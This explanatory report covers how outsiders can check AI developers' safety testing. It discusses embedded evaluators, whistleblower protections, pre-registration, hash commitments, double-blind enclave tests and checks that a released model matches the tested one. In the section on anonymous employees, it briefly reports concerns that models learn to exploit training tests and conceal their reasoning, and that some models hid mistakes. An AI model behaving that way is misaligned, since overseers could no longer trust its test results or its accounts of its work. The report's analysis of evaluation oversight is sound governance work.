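In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence".

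However, two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October, because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. Reuters also saw a contract under which an evaluator could not publish confidential information without the company's consent. One source said Anthropic's position seemed to have changed by 8 October.

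Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. The sources were anonymous and the talks were unfinished, so the account doesn't prove that either company broke a promise. But it suggests that "editorial independence" meant less in the contracts under discussion than most readers of the public statements would have assumed.

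On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR's access had begun and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can question these redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

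METR still can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. A company generally can't make a test score privileged just by sending it to a lawyer, but it may be able to withhold the lawyer's memo about what to do with the score. METR might then see an alarming result without learning why Anthropic left it out of a report.

Anthropic has not given its other evaluators the same freedom. It is creating three tiers of access:

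- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly.
- In the third, which so far means METR, they have similar publication rights and access like that of an employee.

SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. This gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic in a review that readers are supposed to trust, although starting with a trial period is sensible when a company is sharing dangerous information. Anthropic could reduce the conflict by saying in advance what SecureBio must do to move up a tier, as long as the criteria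 concern security and competence, not the findings.

Anthropic has therefore kept its promise in one important case, but its arrangement with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is still at an early stage. Reuters' October articles describe OpenAI's negotiations but mention no permanent team of evaluators there. OpenAI's invitation to METR and Redwood came before Altman's promise and covered a single incident. The White House accord calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to conduct it.

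More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter calling for stricter conditions. They want evaluators to control their findings, have broad access and be safe from retaliation. On 14 October, METR also proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

### Are embedded evaluators worth the risk and cost?

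Developers mainly object that evaluators could take valuable secrets to a competitor. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk but point out that ordinary employees can often move straight to a rival. By contrast, some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule for evaluators could make them less of a threat than the developer's own engineers. Working on the developer's premises can also be safer than working remotely, because the evaluator doesn't need login details that a thief could steal and use from elsewhere.

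Some precautions would weaken the evaluation. Reuters reports that the companies have discussed having their employees watch evaluators work. An engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator about a missing test result with a manager's representative in the room, so METR's proposal for private interviews matters. Another idea is to stop an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make qualified evaluators even scarcer.

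Evaluators can also uncover evidence that hurts a company in court. Charnock's paper cites the bank Capital One, which a federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. If assessments are voluntary, only careful developers that invite evaluators take this risk. A legal requirement, such as Illinois's annual audit, is fairer because it applies to every large developer.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. They would need to vet evaluators, provide computers and assign staff to answer questions, but they already do most of this for new employees. Charnock's team expects the benefits to substantially outweigh the costs but doesn't estimate either. OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident caused great expense and research delays. Preventing one such incident could save enough to pay for many assessments, although nobody has shown that embedded evaluators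 would have prevented that one.

The shortage of evaluators is more serious. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and compared them unfavourably with the teams of examiners stationed at large banks. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called Anthropic's announcement the best news he had seen all week.

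Six people can still detect frequent omissions by checking records at random, but they will probably miss a single hidden result. Suppose a developer has 1,000 records of test runs and has left 50 of them out of its reports. If the evaluators check 60 random records, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 50. If the developer has hidden only one disastrous result, the same sample has a 6% chance of including it. To find that result, a small team probably needs a tip from someone who works for the developer.

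### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from disclosing that it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who no longer trusted the company to handle powerful AI responsibly, left without signing.

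Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity. Within days the company told former employees that it would not take back theirs. It also released them from the promise unless OpenAI had made a matching promise to them. Before that, the threat could keep employees silent even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they couldn't know how the company would react if they spoke.

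A ban on criticism goes further than ordinary confidentiality. A former employee who helped test a model might be able to explain, using only public documents, why its system card was misleading. Even that could have violated OpenAI's old terms. After OpenAI withdrew the ban, former employees could give such opinions, but they still had to keep confidential information secret, which would normally include unpublished test results.

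In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies for anonymous ways to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who went public if those channels failed.

### Which disclosures does the law protect?

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not prevent them from reporting dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employees need reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk,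 or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

These protections suit a safety tester who discovers that a model report omits a bioweapons result. A marketing employee who sees two versions of a results table, however, probably falls outside the definition, although California's general whistleblower law may protect them if they report illegal conduct. SB 53 also doesn't protect an employee who takes the result to a journalist.

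European law covers more people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has expressly applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. It covers acts that defeat the purpose of the rules as well as acts that break them, which could help someone who reports a technically lawful but misleading summary. It also protects public disclosures in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public is in imminent danger.

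The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would give employees and contractors similar protection nationwide. They could report violations of federal law or security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could also report a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if it broke no law. They could report to regulators, Congress or their superiors, and a company could not make them sign these rights away. The bill would not give the same protection to someone who went to the press.

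Even with that bill, an employee might have no protected way to disclose some withheld results. Suppose a developer tests ten variants of a chatbot and publishes only the best score. Or suppose it postpones a worrying but inconclusive safety test until after launch, and its framework doesn't require the test. Customers would want to know in both cases, but the company may have broken no law, and neither result clearly reveals a substantial and specific danger. An employee who tells the public could lose their job and face a lawsuit for breach of confidentiality.

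Legislators could protect employees who show a regulator any evaluation result that contradicts their company's public statements, whether or not the company broke a law. Reports would go to the regulator first, so the protection would not expose dangerous details or trade secrets to the public. Federal law already protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe to be shareholder fraud, and hiding a test result could qualify if the result would matter to investors.

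### What can anonymous employees establish?

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the safety of unreleased models. According to a summary by Daily Sabah, Axios relied on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. They described debates over whether to keep future models inside the companies and whether to continue training new ones. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

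The sources' main technical concerns were that models learn to exploit the tests used in training and increasingly conceal their reasoning. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that an unreleased model isn't necessarily safe, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold releases despite the cost. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow releases. Neither spokesperson denied that employees were worried.

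More than two dozen sources are good evidence that the worry went beyond one or two unhappy people, but much weaker evidence of how common it was, because worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Several may also have been repeating the same internal rumour. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* notes that Axios did not name the employees who feared that profits would come first, so readers can't judge what those employees were in a position to know.

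OpenAI had already disclosed in September that its models sometimes hid mistakes, which supports part of the account given by Axios's sources. But the sources were describing dangerous models and disagreements about what to do with them. Their account doesn't establish that either company falsified or suppressed an evaluation result.

The employees' financial interests are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in premarket trading on the day the article appeared, IBTimes UK reports, citing Yahoo Finance, though the article may not have caused the fall. Employees who own shares generally stand to lose money when people doubt their company's safety, which makes their warnings somewhat more credible, although some may have wanted to win an internal argument.

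The employees got lawmakers' attention by going to the press. Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the following year, and Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. At a congressional hearing, lawmakers could ask which model the employees meant, which test was run and what the score was, then compare the answers with what the company had published.

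## Can a test be arranged so that its result cannot be altered?

Testers can use dated records, cryptography and special hardware to make it very hard to change a test plan after seeing the scores, train a model on secret questions or edit the model's answers. This leaves less tampering for an employee or an embedded evaluator to notice. But a developer can still withhold a result it cannot alter, and none of these methods improves a badly chosen test.

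### Fixing the plan in advance

Pre-registration stops a developer from picking the most convenient of many possible scores. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators define their goals, design the test and write a project plan, which they submit to a repository that records the date. They can make the plan public or show it only to chosen reviewers. Then they collect the data, analyse them and write a final report that explains any departure from the plan.

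The protocol calls for the exact version of the system, the metrics and the statistical thresholds, among other things. A plan meant to prevent manipulation should settle at least the seven points below. The examples come from an imaginary test of how well a model breaks into computer networks.

| Fixed in advance | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The final checkpoint, without refusal training | Testing a weaker or more cautious variant |
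| Tasks | 100 listed tasks, one attempt each | Dropping tasks after seeing which ones the model solved |
| Elicitation | A debugger, and two weeks of prompt tuning on separate practice tasks | Ending the tuning as soon as the score is convenient |
| Scoring | Share of tasks solved, with refusals reported separately | Choosing the kinder marking rule afterwards |
| Threshold | A score above 40% requires more safeguards | Raising the threshold above the score |
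| Stopping rule | All 100 attempts, regardless of early results | Ending the test during a lucky run |
| Publication date | Before the model's release | Holding back the result until customers have decided |

The stopping rule can greatly change a model's chance of passing as safe. Suppose a model passes if it scores 40% or less, would succeed on half of such tasks, and makes independent attempts. If testers make all 100 attempts, it has about a 3% chance of passing. If they may check the score after 20 attempts, stop if it is 40% or less and otherwise carry on to 100, the chance rises to about 26%.

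*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers experiments that give some people access to AI and compare them with others, such as Active Site's biology trial. Under its 33 guidelines, researchers should register the full plan before they start, keep the AI model's version constant and score both groups by the same rules. They should also avoid changing a metric during the study, but if they have to, they should report the results under both the old and new metrics.

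The guidelines also lower the significance threshold for new claims from the usual p-value of 0.05 to 0.005. If researchers measure 20 independent outcomes that AI doesn't affect, the chance that at least one looks significant falls from 64% to about 10%. But to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect, they need about 70% more participants, or roughly 260 people in a trial like Active Site's, which had 153.

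Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, as their creators acknowledge. The creators also warn that pre-registration does little to protect against selective reporting if researchers don't disclose the outcomes.

### Does pre-registration prevent exploration?

Testers often learn the most from something they didn't plan for. For example, Astra's use of a different published flaw on ExploitBench led OpenAI to build a better test. Pre-registration would still have let OpenAI investigate this, and would only have required it to label the new analysis as unplanned and report the planned score as well.

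Carro and colleagues consider departures from a plan completely acceptable if evaluators explain them clearly. Their protocol includes pilot tests, after which evaluators can correct the plan and record what they changed. This flexibility is necessary, but a developer could misuse it to drop an unwelcome task by calling it "broken" and giving a plausible explanation. Readers would at least know that the developer had dropped a task and could ask whether it had applied the same check to the others.

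### How far has pre-registration spread?

Apart from the AI Security Institute's plans, the clearest examples come from research, not from developers' release decisions. *PROMPT* (Hu, Sandhu and Wasif, 2026) offers a pre-registered protocol for testing the parts of medical AI prompts, with locked test material and scorers who don't know which prompt produced an answer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, registered its plan on a public site and lists its deviations from that plan. The researchers registered the plan before posting the paper, but the date alone doesn't show that they did so before seeing any results.

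*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) examines how researchers who use AI models in their work can get the result they want by choosing among models and settings. The study team first tried 11 configurations on each of 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 they registered the data, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with a rule for choosing future models. They then tested the six eligible models that came out afterwards. They could not have seen those results before registering the plan, because the models did not exist yet.

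An outside evaluator could easily copy this approach by registering one plan for every new flagship model from the leading companies. It works less well for a developer, which has early checkpoints of its next model long before the public does. The developer would have to register before training starts.

Ghosh and colleagues pre-registered their review of the research on AI evaluation, but they found no pre-registered plans linked to the benchmarks in their system. One likely reason is lack of time before a release, since Carro and colleagues say their protocol doesn't suit evaluations with very short deadlines. But a developer can write most of the plan months earlier. OpenAI, for example, already knows which dangers its policy covers, and it could reuse much of one model's plan for the next.

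### Committing to a secret plan

A developer that has good reason not to publish its plan for a bioweapons test can still prove later what the plan was by publishing a hash of it beforehand. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and the same file always gives the same string. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" gives a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to an unknown file, or to make two different files with the same string.

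A developer could commit to a test in four steps:

1. It writes the plan, which includes the hash of the model file, and adds a long random number.
2. It publishes the hash of this document on a site that records the date and doesn't allow edits.
3. It runs the test.
4. It reveals the document, and anyone can calculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

If the developer had quietly raised the threshold from 40% to 50%, the two strings would not match. Without the random number, someone who knew everything in the plan except the threshold could find it by hashing 100 versions, with thresholds from 1% to 100%, and seeing which one matched. The developer doesn't have to reveal the model, because an auditor with access to the model file can check its hash privately.

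This method has three gaps. First, a developer could run the test in secret, see the result and then commit to a plan that suits it. An evaluator can prevent this by choosing the questions only after the developer has committed to a model.

Second, the developer could commit to two plans, one with a threshold of 40% and one with 50%, and reveal only the convenient one. The remedy is a numbered public register in which a developer must open every entry by a set date. Readers could then see which entries had stayed closed, though they wouldn't know about tests the developer never registered.

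Third, the hash can reveal a change to the plan but not a false score. A developer could commit to a threshold of 40%, measure 45% and report 35%. Someone else would have to run the test or inspect the logs to catch this.

Few people seem to use such commitments for AI tests. *PRML*, a request for funding to develop a standard format for them, describes adoption as close to zero. Its author therefore has an interest in emphasising the problem, but the lack of linked plans in the system built by Ghosh and colleagues also suggests low adoption. A related proposal, *Hashmarks*, applies cryptography to a test's correct answers, so that an auditor can test a model's dangerous knowledge without exposing the answers to everyone who handles the test.

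### The double-blind test of Gemini

Evaluators who test a private model usually send their questions to the developer's computers, where the developer could read them and train its next model on them. The developer could instead give evaluators the model's weights, but developers almost never do this. In the summer of 2026, Google DeepMind and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, tried a method that hides the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluators.

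In medicine, "double-blind" means that neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the real drug. Here it means that neither side can see the other's secrets. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the questions came from an unused reserve set for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. The test ran in an enclave, a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read them. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, a newsletter, summarises the partners' technical report. The test went roughly as follows:

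1. Google and AVERI submitted their code through PySyft, a program made by the non-profit OpenMined, and agreed on who would receive the results. Nothing could run until both had approved it.
2. The enclave produced an attestation, a signed statement of what hardware and software it was using. This let each side check that the enclave would run the approved code.
3. Google's model weights and AVERI's questions entered the enclave in encrypted form.
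4. Gemini answered the questions inside the enclave. Google could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, and AVERI could not see the weights.
5. AVERI alone decrypted the answers and graded them. It then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and a few figures.

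The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation using its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore. On 27 August the partners published their method but no safety score for either evaluation.

The 2026 pilot was a big advance on a 2024 trial in which OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute used GPT-2, a small, obsolete public model, and five rows of a public dataset. The trial showed that the software worked, but neither side had anything to protect. The pilot involved real secrets, although Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in a family that was already more than a year old.

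### How much did AVERI have to trust Google?

Attestation can show that an enclave is running the code both sides approved. But AVERI could not read all of Google's code, because some of it contained trade secrets. The design therefore restricts the hidden sections to a list of approved operations, none of which can reach the network. AVERI can then be confident that the code it can't read has no way to send AVERI's questions to Google.

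The pilot did not fully follow this design. Rewriting Gemini's software to fit the rules would have taken too much work, so it still had parts that nobody outside Google could inspect or restrict. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Google also supplied the enclave's operating system, which outsiders can't rebuild from its source code to confirm that it matches. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. A determined Google might therefore have found a way to cheat, but it would have had to tamper with security systems that its cloud customers also rely on, which would be far riskier than reading a log of questions.

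Attesting the code doesn't show that the weights are the right ones. Google could have loaded a version of Gemini with extra safety training, and the approved code would still have run it. To rule this out, the parties would need to record the hash of the weights in the enclave and compare it with the hash of the model that customers use.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents the pilot as a defence against contamination. The defence is strong because Google can't easily train a model on questions it has never seen. The pilot also prevented Google from editing answers or marking them generously. However, the public learned nothing about how safe Gemini is. Google and AVERI were entitled to keep a trial run private, but the same arrangement could produce an accurate and alarming result that only the developer and evaluator ever see.

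Brundage said AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and took no payment for the pilot. It accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

### Is the public model the one that was tested?

Even a perfect test of one model provides little information about another. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, warn that a developer could test one version and release another, because the version that does best in an audit may not sell best. They suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about how the model works. Evaluators would include it in their reports, and customers would see it when they used the model.

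Identifiers would help most when developers are careless. If the improved o1 of December 2024 had carried a new identifier, anyone could have seen that OpenAI's system card did not cover it. Identifiers would protect less against deceit, because the developer assigns them and could give two different models the same one.

A hash is harder to fake when the public can download the model. If LMArena had published the hash of the Llama 4 file behind Meta's high ranking, anyone with the public version could have found out in minutes that the two files were different. That would have forced Meta to explain the difference, though the hash would not have shown how large it was, because changing even one of the billions of numbers in a file produces a completely different hash.

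Most leading models run only on their developers' computers, so customers cannot check the model's files themselves. The developer could run the model in a secure enclave that attests to the hash of its weights, and customers' software could compare that hash with the one in the evaluator's report. The attestation would also have to cover the filters and hidden instructions around the model, because a developer can change a product's behaviour by changing those alone.

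Until then, evaluators can query the public model through an anonymous account and compare its answers with the tested model's. Suppose the tested model refuses 95% of harmful requests and the public one refuses 85%. With 200 requests to each, evaluators have a better than 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the public model instead refuses 93%, they need about 2,200 requests to each for an 80% chance. This method can therefore detect a crude substitution with few requests, but it will often miss a subtle one.

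### What each method leaves open

| Method | What it blocks or exposes | What it leaves open | Cost and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-registration | Changing tasks, scoring or thresholds after seeing results | Secret trial runs, false scores, unregistered tests | Staff time, and a public plan may reveal sensitive methods |
| Hash commitment | Secretly rewriting a plan | False scores, and extra plans that the developer never reveals | Almost free, and the plan stays secret until the developer reveals it |
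| Double-blind enclave | Training on the questions, editing answers, generous marking by the developer | A special variant, or a result that stays private | Long negotiations, but both sides keep their secrets |
| Checks of model identity | Testing one version and selling another | Anything wrong with the test itself | Cheap for behaviour and downloadable files, harder for private models |

None of these methods shows that a developer reported every test, tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, or tested the right thing. A developer could pre-register a test of network attacks in which the model has no debugger, commit to the plan with a hash, run the test in an enclave and release exactly the model it tested. A score of 0% would then be genuine, but of little use if real attackers have debuggers.

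A public plan lets critics object to the missing debugger before anyone knows the score, when the developer has less reason to defend its choice. If the plan is private, an independent reviewer would have to raise the objection. *Audit Cards* (2025) recommends that evaluators also report who they are, what access and resources they had, and who reviewed their work. These details would help readers notice when a rigorous test answers only a narrow question.

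Enclaves could make it harder to elicit a model's best performance. An evaluator normally looks at a model's failures, changes the prompts or tools and tries again. If both sides have to approve each new piece of code, each attempt could take much longer. Enclaves therefore seem better suited to a fixed set of questions than to an open-ended search for weaknesses.

### When are the costs worth paying?

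Computing is a minor part of the burden of a double-blind test. MINT reports that encryption adds less than 5% to the computing needed, a figure based on measurements by the chipmaker Nvidia. Legal agreements and code reviews took far more effort. Later tests should take less work if the parties can reuse their contracts and approved code, but larger models will bring new engineering problems. Flash-Lite fitted on a single chip, while the biggest models need many chips working together, and the partners have not yet tried a test on that scale.

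An enclave is hard to justify for a public benchmark, since there are no secret questions to protect and outsiders can rerun the test once the model is on sale. It makes more sense for a government's test of cyberattack skills, where a leak of the questions could endanger real systems. An evaluator could also use an enclave for its secret questions and work at the developer's offices when it needs to experiment freely.

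Pre-registration costs much less, although Carro and colleagues acknowledge that it requires evaluators to keep records throughout a project. They argue that careful planning also saves money, for example when evaluators realise before an expensive test that they have too few tasks to answer their question. Adding a hash costs almost nothing more. A developer that already writes a plan before testing a model could publish the plan's hash the same day without revealing any secrets.
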